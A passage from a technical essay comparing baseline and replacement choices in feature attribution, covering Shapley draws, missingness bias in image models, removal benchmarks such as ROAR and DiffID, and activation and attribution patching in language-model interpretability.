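In another experiment, Frye and colleagues knew in advance what made an input unusual. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, an algorithm for detecting outliers, classified all points correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores. With marginal draws, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise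 level and two thirds at the highest. With conditional draws, far fewer were wrong.

This test defines a correct answer in a way that favours conditional draws, much as the linear test favoured marginal ones. But it also shows a fault in marginal draws. They combine values from different points, which breaks the correlations between features. This turned ordinary points into outliers, and the forest's outputs for these artificial outliers distorted the scores.

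### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. They favor marginal draws for an applicant who wants to know what to change to get a loan. They tested this with a logistic regression trained on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score, set up to ten of them to their average values, and measured how far the predicted odds of default fell. The odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly the feature's marginal score. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one entry without affecting the others, which may not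 be true of income and debts.

Their second case is scientific discovery. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of these genes, chosen at random. Then they trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. A ranking by conditional scores found more of the 40 genes, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. But an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with marginal draws. Tuning and training it took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

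If the features are independent, marginal and conditional draws have the same distribution. Otherwise, a third option is to account for how features influence each other outside the model, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does. In the example with f = x1, suppose the correlation exists because x2 influences x1. Setting x2 to 1 then raises x1 to 0.9 on average, and the scores are (0.55, 0.45). If x1 influences x2 instead, or something else influences both, setting x2 has no effect on x1 and the scores are (1, 0). This method therefore requires knowing which of these cases holds.

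Researchers haven't settled the dispute. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy", and even lists Frye and colleagues as supporters of marginal draws. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional draws as the standard and leaves marginal ones aside. For an applicant who asks how the bank's model used her entries, marginal draws seem the better default, because they never give credit to an entry that the model doesn't use. An auditor who suspects that other entries stand in for sex needs conditional draws, or at least a separate check of the correlations.

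### Filling holes in images

For images, conditional draws require a way to generate plausible pixels. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues removed a patch by sampling replacements that fit the surrounding pixels and averaging the classifier's output over these samples.

In the example with f = x1 at (1, 1), removing only x1 in this way lowers the output from 1 to 0.9 on average, so x1 gets a score of 0.1. With a marginal draw, it would get 1. The second feature gets 0 either way, because redrawing a feature the model ignores doesn't change the output. Removing one feature at a time with conditional draws therefore satisfies Sensitivity(b). Shapley values with conditional draws violate it, because the score for x2 also depends on cases where x1 is removed and x2 stays, partly revealing x1.

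The score of 0.1 measures what x1 adds to the information in x2. Likewise, a patch of blue sky gets little credit because the surrounding sky predicts it. But a patch in the middle of a dog's back also gets little credit for the same reason, even if the classifier relies on fur.

Generative inpainting, which Chang and colleagues used for explanations in 2019, fills the removed region using a network trained to fill holes in photographs. The result looks more natural than a grey square, but the score now depends on two networks. If the hole covers a dog's snout, a good inpainter may draw another snout, so the classifier's output hardly changes and the snout appears unimportant. A poor inpainter may leave a smudge that the classifier reacts to, or add an object that wasn't there. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects the classifier or the inpainter.

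Conditional scores for tables have the same weakness when a second model has to learn the conditional distribution, because an error in that model can change an applicant's explanation even though the bank's model stays the same. This applies to both methods that Frye and colleagues offer. One trains a generative model to produce the missing values, and the other trains a model to predict v(S) directly, which is more accurate and stable but less flexible.

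### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied simpler replacements. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which needs a value at every pixel because it slides its filters across the whole image. For ViT-S, a vision transformer, they left the patches out. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position, and can run with some tokens missing.

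When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50 assigned many images to a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, because the model responds to the replacement rather than to the rest of the image. ViT-S still spread its predictions roughly evenly over the classes.

Removing the least relevant patches first also changed ResNet-50's predictions quickly. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new class was usually still related to the old one.

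The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different replacement colours for the regions it switches off. For ResNet-50, the most important regions under any two colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. For ViT-S they were necessarily identical, because the regions were removed by dropping their tokens, which involves no colour. Blackening the regions that LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as blackening randomly ranked regions.

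The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method. Jain and colleagues mention that vision transformers also cope better with partly covered images, so dropping tokens may not explain the whole difference.

One can also reduce the bias without switching to a transformer. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, and its predictions then changed much less often. But the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) keeps the network unchanged and corrects its outputs with an affine function, which can rescale, mix and shift the class scores. The bias grows with the share of features removed, so the paper recommends fitting a separate correction for each level, such as 10% or 20%. This takes much less computation than retraining, but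 it can't restore information that the network lost while processing the black patches.

### What replaces a dropped token

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses token dropping to test whether a model relies on misleading cues. It shows partly masked photographs that vision transformers classify correctly but ResNet-50 does not, and claims that dropping tokens can avoid missingness bias entirely.

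This claim seems too strong. The remaining tokens still encode their positions, so the network has access to the shape of the removed region, and a model trained only on complete images was not trained on such a set of tokens.

Dropping a token also has an implicit reference. An attention layer computes weighted averages of the tokens' contents, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If we drop the first, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4. We would get the same result by keeping the first token's weight of 0.5 and replacing its content with this average of the other two. The replacement therefore comes from the rest of the image, and it differs between layers and between the tokens that receive the average. It may well be more neutral than black, but the user cannot choose or inspect it.

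Token dropping also cannot remove a region smaller than one patch, and a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has only 196 patches of 16 × 16.

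## What removal tests can show about a baseline

The arguments for black, blurred or random baselines rest mostly on what each one seems to represent. To compare baselines by measurement, researchers usually run a removal test, in which they replace the features with the highest attribution scores and record how far the model's output falls. A steep fall suggests that the model relies on those features, but the researchers still have to choose the replacement value.

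### A comparison on 1,000 photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ran this test on integrated gradients (IG) with different baselines, including baseline distributions. It used the image classifier Inception V4 and 1,000 test photographs that the model classified correctly. Each attribution used 500 samples. The test removed a growing share of the top-ranked pixels by setting them to the mean or to their values in a blurred copy, and tracked the correct class's logit as a fraction of its original value. A random ranking served as a control.

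Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. In the article, the blurred baseline and the blurring test used the same blur width, so removing a pixel meant replacing it with its value in the baseline.

Since neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, a second version of the test removed a whole box of pixels around the heatmap's centre of mass. All baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The main object in a photograph is usually near the middle, as is the centre of mass of random noise, so this version was of little use for distinguishing good maps from useless ones.

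Scores averaged over a baseline distribution settle more slowly, so giving every baseline 500 samples probably put the distributions at a disadvantage.

### Each baseline wins its own test

In a linear model, we can prove that no baseline does better on a removal test than the replacement value itself. Replacing a feature lowers the output by exactly the feature's IG score under that baseline, so removing features in order of these scores, highest first, lowers the output as much as possible at every stage.

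For the saver with the two investments x1 and x2, the replacement value determines which removal causes the larger fall:

| Investment removed first | Fall after resetting it to zero | Fall after resetting it to last year's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 105,000 | 5,250 |
| x2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With a baseline of zero, IG ranks x1 first and does best on the test that resets investments to zero. With last year's holdings as the baseline, it ranks x2 first and does best on the other test.

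The same thing happens in the two-feature example, min(1, x1 + x2) at (2, 1). With the baseline (2, −2), IG gives all the credit to the second income. If the test also replaces removed incomes with their baseline values, removing the second income lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing the first changes nothing. With (−1, 1) as both the baseline and the source of replacement values, the first income gets all the credit, and removing it causes the whole fall. If the test replaces removed incomes with zeros, the output stays at 1 after the first removal and drops to 0 after the second, whichever income we remove first, so the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

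There is no such guarantee for a deep network, because IG moves all features together while the test removes a few at a time. But the bias probably remains. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the question of whether the uniform baseline would do even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, but doesn't run the experiment.

### DiffID

More recently, Kim and colleagues evaluated Spectral IG mainly with a score called DiffID, which combines two tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph, most important first, and the insertion test adds them to an empty starting image in the same order. Each test's score is the model's average confidence as the pixels change, and DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score. For IG with a black baseline on ResNet18, DiffID is 0.256 − 0.097 = 0.159.

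Kim and colleagues also varied the baseline, using the same network and 500 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred one nearly doubles IG's score. In the main comparison, IG and Spectral IG both start from a black image, and Spectral IG leads by 0.19. With the blurred baseline it leads by only 0.01, so most of its lead on this network depends on the choice of black. Blur IG, the runner-up in the main comparison with 0.312, integrates from a blurred image by design, and ordinary IG comes close to that score when it also starts from a blurred image.

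No baseline is best for all three methods. IG does better with the mean than with zero, which agrees with the comparison by Arras and colleagues that Morasso and colleagues cite, but Spectral IG does better with zero.

DiffID needs replacement values because deletion must fill in the removed pixels and insertion must start from some image. Kim and colleagues don't state which values they used. If insertion started from a blurred photograph, IG did best with the baseline that matched the test. That match couldn't fully explain IG's result, however, because Guided IG and Spectral IG did best with other baselines on the same test. Kim and colleagues hold that taking the difference between the insertion and deletion curves cancels distortions caused by unnatural inputs, but this works only for distortions that raise or lower both curves by the same amount.

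They also ran ROAD on the same networks. ROAD fills in removed pixels with estimated values and compares removing the least important pixels first with removing the most important first. Spectral IG came first again, but the order below it changed. SAMP, a method that searches for a path by removing and inserting influential pixels, ranked third of ten on ResNet18 by DiffID and eighth by ROAD. On VGG16 it went from fifth to last. The two tests differ in more than their replacement values, so we can't attribute the whole change to those values, but a method's rank in one removal test needn't carry over to another.

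### Retraining after removal

The output can also fall because the altered image differs from those the network was trained on, as in missingness bias. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, its accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original fall came from the difference between the altered photographs and the training images.

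Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the mean, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. An attribution scores better when this accuracy is lower. They applied ROAR to 18 methods on three photograph collections and trained five networks for each setting. Plain gradients and IG did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but two variants, one that squares the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

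IG did poorly with a black baseline in a test that replaced pixels with the mean. With that baseline, IG gives black pixels no credit, although the test changes them. We can't tell from this experiment how IG would have done with a mean baseline. *GANMEX* later used ROAR to compare baselines for distinguishing pairs of classes, and its generated images of the other class did better than zeros or samples from the data.

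Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs by changing the model under test. If a bank's model uses only x1 but x2 always equals x1, a model retrained without x1 can use x2 and be just as accurate, so ROAR rates the correct explanation as uninformative. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. They suggest removing different shares of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

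Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features. All 16 shared a source of noise, but only four contained information about the label. They deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the test reached the informative ones. They take this as evidence that retraining gives the correct result. But a least-squares model generally also puts weight on the other 12 features, because they help it subtract the shared noise, so removing them damages the original model. The test without retraining correctly detected this reliance, while ROAR correctly showed which features predict the label.

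### Smooth maps do better

An attribution map can get a good ROAR score without depending on the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about a model. One scattered the removed pixels over the image, and the other removed a single rectangle, which can hide a whole bird. With half the pixels removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with scattered removal and 28% with the rectangle.

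Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps, or replaced each score with the highest one nearby. These operations use only the map, so by the data processing inequality from information theory, they can't add information about the model. Blurring still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its method's maps made them perform as well as the best ones in a ROAR test on small photographs.

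Their theoretical example shows why a removal test can give a poor score to an attribution that correctly reports which feature a model relies on. Suppose two features are independent coin tosses and the label always equals the first. If a model relies on the second feature, a correct attribution will mark the second. Removing that feature scores poorly because the label can still be determined from the first. An attribution that always marks the first feature gets a perfect score, even though it is the same for every model.

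This matters for baselines because some produce smoother maps than others. It may also explain part of Spectral IG's success, since its maps contain less speckle than IG's. In Kim and colleagues' ROAR test, removing half the pixels by Spectral IG's ranking lowered accuracy to about 30%, the largest drop of any method they compared.

### Fixing the perturbation first

Instead of hiding the choice of replacement value inside a test, one can make it part of the definition. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, start with a perturbation I, which may be random, and subtract it from the input. An explanation Φ with one number per feature has the infidelity

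average over I of (I1·Φ1 + … + Id·Φd − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

The sum is the change the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. The measure resembles Sensitivity-n but uses squared errors instead of correlation, so it penalises scores of the wrong size.

Yeh and colleagues prove that several known methods have the lowest possible infidelity, each for a different perturbation. The gradient is the best explanation for a vanishingly small change to one feature at a time, occlusion for setting single features to zero, and the Shapley values for one particular distribution over groups of features. If the perturbation I is always x − x', where x' is the baseline, every explanation that satisfies completeness is equally good. In these results, the explanation Φ must be multiplied by the size of the change to give contributions.

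In the two-feature example, the predicted change is simply the sum of the removed features' scores:

| Perturbation | Occlusion (0, 0) | IG (2/3, 1/3) | Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One income set to zero, chosen at random | 0 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Both incomes set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion scores perfectly in the first row and worst in the second. Users therefore can't choose a baseline or a method by infidelity until they have decided which changes matter, but at least that decision is visible.

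Yeh and colleagues scored slopes and marginal effects separately. To test slopes on handwritten digits, they moved the image towards a noisy baseline. IG without its factor x − x' did better than the gradient, with an infidelity of 2.75 compared with 4.12. To test marginal effects, they removed square patches. IG again did better on the digits, with an infidelity of 1.88 compared with 2.38 for the gradient times the difference from the baseline. On ImageNet the two were almost level, at 0.24 and 0.25. An explanation that they optimised for removing squares scored 0.04 there, which is unsurprising because the test also removed squares.

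### Models with a planted cue

Another way to deal with the missing ground truth is to train a model to rely on known features. Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption, then asked 16 people to tell from heatmaps which half a model used. People were right 47% of the time with gradients and 53% with IG, compared with 50% for guessing. With an explanation that minimised infidelity when one half of the image was removed, they were right 88% of the time.

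This is good evidence that a perturbation suited to the question helps people answer it. But the researchers knew where the cue could be and defined the perturbation accordingly. Someone with that knowledge could find the answer without a heatmap by covering each half of the image in turn.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a version of decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which a patch in the top left corner gives away the answer. The patch has brightness 255·y/9 for the digit y. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients, with the training images as references, highlighted the patch. A blurred edge detector instead highlighted the digit, which looks more sensible to a person but is wrong about what this network relied on.

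IG with a black baseline can also miss an important feature in this dataset. For the digit 0, the formula gives a brightness of 0, so the patch is black. IG must then give the corner a score of zero, even if the network uses it to recognise the digit. References from the training data avoid this problem.

A planted cue can show that a baseline fails in a known case. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the baseline works on ordinary photographs, because their overlapping features are much harder to find than a cue confined to one corner.

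### No better than guessing about nearby changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* what a user can infer from the scores, a question that removal tests do not address. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would help her, and a hospital might want to know whether small changes to a watermark would alter a diagnosis.

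Suppose the applicant has a single income of 2 and the baseline is 0. The bank might score an income x with any of these functions:

- x/2
- min(1, x)
- min(x, 3 − x)

All three return 0 at the baseline and 1 at her income, so completeness gives her income a score of 1 in each case. But a small raise would increase the first output, leave the second unchanged and lower the third.

The theorem generalises this example under three conditions. First, the method must satisfy completeness and linearity, as IG and SHAP do. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would have in its own function. Second, the baseline, whether fixed or a distribution, must lie at least partly outside the interval around the feature's value that the user cares about. Third, for any behaviour of interest inside the interval, the possible models must include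 one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, a rule that uses only the scores can't be guaranteed to tell any two kinds of behaviour inside the interval apart, such as rising and falling, better than a coin toss. For any score and any behaviour inside the interval, some model has both, because one can adjust the function outside the interval to produce that score. The same adjustment is possible for every baseline outside the interval, so choosing a better one there doesn't help.

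This is a statement about the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and changed individual features of 20 examples by up to 10% of their range in either direction. They then tested whether the scores could predict two effects on the output, namely whether increasing a feature would raise it and whether changing the feature would alter it strongly. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every case. IG did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zeros, but was often close to guessing with both. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, none of the methods was much better than chance.

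These experiments also use a fixed, small perturbation, which should favour methods that measure small changes, so the gradient's failure on images is more informative than IG's. Apparently, even a 10% change to an image is too large for the slope at x to be a reliable guide to its effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient detects whether a model reacts to small enough changes in a feature. Their statement uses one step size for a whole class of models, which seems too strong, because how small the change must be depends on the model. For example, min(1, x) has a slope of zero at an income of 1.01, just like a constant function, but its output falls if the income drops by 0.02.

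The theorem does not change what a contribution means. IG's scores still divide the difference between f(x) and f(x') among the features, and for linear models they also show the direction in which each feature acts. It is a mistake, however, to read a positive score as advice to increase the feature. The saver would make this mistake if she put her next dollar into x1 because it had contributed more than x2.

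Someone who wants to know how nearby changes affect the output can make them and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that random trials are enough to detect whether the output reacts to a feature, provided there is a known limit on how steep the function can be. By their formula, if no slope exceeds 1, five runs have an over 90% chance of finding a change of at least 0.01 within a range of 0.05. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, reaching about 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. The bank's applicant has an easier case because she can ask for her score at the one income she expects to earn next year.

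## The same choice for a network's internal activations

Attribution methods can also divide credit among activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers do this to find the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. A part can be an attention head, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as praise.

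In a common test, a language model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A good model answers "Mary". Let M be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Researchers compare this prompt with a baseline prompt, such as the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

### Patching a component

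Let a be a component's activation on the first prompt and a' its activation on the second. Activation patching runs the model on the first prompt, replaces a with a', and recomputes the later layers. With δ = a' − a, the effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

This is a global perturbation. Δ is an occlusion score with its sign reversed, so a negative Δ means that the component supports the answer "Mary". Each component needs its own run, so testing many components takes a lot of compute. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, or connections between components (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

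Attribution patching is the local counterpart. It multiplies the slopes at a by the same change:

Δ̂ = ∂M/∂a1·δ1 + … + ∂M/∂ad·δd

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the next component's input. Hanna and colleagues point out that this is essentially gradient × (x − x') applied inside the network.

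If two hidden activations are (2, 1) on the first prompt and (0, 0) on the second, and the rest of the network computes min(1, a1 + a2), both kinds of patching give both activations a score of 0, as occlusion and the gradient did for the two incomes. Researchers often judge methods that need less compute by comparing them with activation patching, but activation patching gives only the exact effect of replacing one component at a time and can miss redundant components.

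### When the linear estimate fails

Attribution patching estimates even single replacements badly if the slope at a differs from the slopes between a and a'. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives saturation as an example. Saturation also happens inside attention heads, because they compute their weights with a softmax. *AtP* (2024) therefore recomputes the softmax exactly when patching the vectors that determine these weights, and uses gradients only for the later steps.

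The estimate fails completely when researchers measure the effect of patching, as they often do, by the KL divergence between the model's original and patched output distributions. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Before any patching they are equal, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. EAP then gives every edge a score of zero.

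The estimate can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that EAP scores were typically about twice the measured effects and explained only 27% of their variance. For the worst outliers, the effect rose steeply near the first prompt and flattened towards the second, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as a Taylor series whose leading term is ½·δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. They found almost no correlation (r = 0.04) between this term and an estimate from the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, because most of the curvature comes from later layers. They therefore compute the term for the whole remaining network, which takes one additional backward pass.

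This correction works if the curve bends gently, but it does little on a wide plateau. On the earlier saturating curve, M(a) = 1 − e^(−5a), patching a from 1 to 0 changes the output by −0.993, but adding the second-order term only moves the estimate from −0.034 to −0.118. The ratio of the second term to the first is 2.5 here, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use as a warning sign, so the ratio does detect the problem. In GPT-2, activation patching ranked one attention head seventh in importance, attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the corrected version ranked it 12th.

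Zhang and Wang tested 14 model-task combinations. On the five most important components, attribution patching's average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the true effects. Splitting the replacement into five steps and correcting each one lowered the error from 20% to 4% for Llama-3.1-8B on the task with Mary and John, but only from 53% to 49% on factual questions. On factual questions for a smaller model, integrating the gradient over ten steps also left an error of 64%. By completeness, this integral should approach the exact effect of patching one component as the number of steps grows, so an error this large suggests either very abrupt changes along the path or a mismatch between the quantities compared.

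A few components may cause most of the error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) trace 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example to four components (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). Because a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task, they measure that error exactly on some prompts and add the average to the estimates for others. This reduced the error of average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79%.

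Attribution patching can approximate activation patching well in one model but poorly in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in models that control robots. In one model, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods' results was only 0.089. When the instruction's direction changed, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change, but activation patching measured a negative effect.

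### Integrated gradients between two prompts

The hybrid version, EAP-IG, averages the slopes at several points between the prompts. Let z and z' be the embeddings of the two prompts and L = −M the loss. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(a'u − au) · (1/m) · (sum of ∂L/∂(input of v) at z' + (k/m)·(z − z') for k = 1, …, m)

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. As with IG, the average can include steep slopes that are absent at the first prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still gives this as the reason for preferring EAP-IG to EAP. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable, because its gradient is generally nonzero at the blended prompts.

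EAP-IG doesn't inherit completeness, however, because it moves the embeddings in a straight line, and the activations inside the network needn't change at a constant rate along that line. Suppose an activation is a = x², the output is min(1, a), and x is 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. As x moves in a straight line, the slope of the output with respect to a is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the rest, so it averages 1/2. Since a changes by 4, the score has size 2, although the output changes by only 1. If we moved a itself in a straight line, the slope would be 1 on a quarter of the path, and the score would have the correct size. A variant of EAP-IG interpolates between activations, but the compute it needs grows with the number of layers.

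This may be why Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates of single effects were not consistently more accurate than EAP's. EAP-IG's estimates were better for finding a circuit, a small set of edges that can reproduce the behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations on all other edges with their values on the second prompt and checking how much of the original score remains. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP had missed an essential edge near the input. EAP-IG avoided this. On the task with Mary and John, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's score, while circuits from exact patching exceeded 80%.

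*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, averages the gap between circuit and model over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. For the small model Qwen-2.5 on the same task, the gap was 0.15 with EAP and 0.02 with EAP-IG. It was 0.49 with exact patching of single edges, not far below the 0.72 of random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this compute-heavy method, but also that the effects of replacing edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of replacing them together, as with min(1, a1 + a2). In a later competition on the benchmark, entrants improved results by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

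### What "without this component" means

All of these formulas need a replacement value a'. Taking a' from a matched second prompt keeps most of the information in the first, so it tests only the difference between the two prompts. If the second prompt has "Sally" in place of "John", the component can still signal that the sentence needs a name. Mueller and colleagues say that this choice of prompt largely defines the task. Many behaviours have no obvious matched prompt, so researchers use one of four replacements that don't depend on the current prompt.

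A small model with output min(1, a) + b shows how they differ. The activation a is 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the rest, while b is 3 on every prompt. The last two columns give the average squared change in the output after replacing a or b.

| Replacement | "Without this component" means | Replacing a | Replacing b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | The component adds nothing | 0.5 | 9 |
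| Mean | It has its average value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Resampled | It has its value on a random other prompt | 0.5 | 0 |
| Optimized | It has the constant value that changes the output least | 0.25 | 0 |

Replacing activations with zero makes b seem far more important than a, but with any other replacement, only a matters. An engineer who wants to shrink the network by deleting a component needs the results for zero. But b has the same value on every prompt, so it can't explain why the model answers one prompt differently from another. Zero can also lie outside a component's normal range, which alone can disrupt later layers.

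Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose the optimized constant. They argue that replacing a component deletes information about the prompt and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, a resampled activation can make later layers treat the prompt as a different one. The mean can mislead too. In the small model, the mean of a is 2, so the output is the same as when a is 4. The optimized value, 0.5, gives an output halfway between the two possibilities.

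No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less harm on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and the average harm of a mixture can't be below that of its best member. Li and Janson therefore attribute any harm beyond that of the best constant to spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, replacing it with the optimized constant did 11% of the harm of replacing it with zero, 18% of the harm of resampling and 33% of the harm of using the mean. The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. The rank correlation with the ranking from matched prompts was 0.59 for zero and 0.91 for the optimized constant.

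Like the mean and resampling, the optimized constant can miss the importance of a component whose output barely varies across the dataset. Suppose a head signals that the next word should be a name. If every prompt in the dataset calls for a name, the signal hardly varies, and replacing it with a constant has little effect. The head then seems unimportant, although the model might not produce a name without it. Adding other kinds of sentences to the dataset would change the result, so the choice of dataset matters here as much as the choice of baseline distribution does for inputs.

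In another experiment, Li and Janson asked where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. The standard procedure adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. They repeated it with an optimized constant in place of the noisy embeddings:

| Attention layers restored, at the last token | Noise | Optimized constant |
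| --- | --- | --- |
| Best group of five layers | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With noise, the best group recovers about three times as much as the middle layers, so the middle layers seem to contribute something. The ratio rises to 25 with the constant, and the middle layers hardly seem to matter. Li and Janson regard the second result as more precise. It shows a larger difference, but there is no independent evidence of where the model retrieves these facts.

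*MIB* compares replacement values by the circuits they produce. For GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, EAP's circuits had a gap of 0.03 when the replacement values came from matched prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimized constants. However, the evaluation also uses matched prompts to replace everything outside the circuit, so Mueller and colleagues say this result is expected. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and scored each method by how well it separates the edges inside that circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On this test, which needs no replacement values of its own, means scored 0.78, optimized constants 0.77 and matched prompts 0.73. These differences are small and come from a single model, but matched prompts no longer have a large advantage.

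### Features that are usually zero

Sparse autoencoders make the choice of baseline especially important because most of their features are inactive on any given input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 small on sentences from film reviews. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a review is positive. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features. They then attributed the probes' outputs to the features with SHAP, IG and gradient × (x − x').

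About 87% of the feature values are zero. With a baseline of zero, an inactive feature would always get a score of zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore use the mean of 100 training sentences as the baseline for IG and the gradient method, and the same sentences as SHAP's background. If a feature for complaints has a weight of −2 and a mean of 0.1, its absence from a sentence contributes (0 − 0.1) × (−2) = +0.2 to the positive score. This seems reasonable, since a review without complaints is more likely to be positive.

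To test whether the scores reflect causal effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". In the main test, they added a fixed amount to each of the 116 features at the last token. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these effects, first ignoring signs and then including them. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

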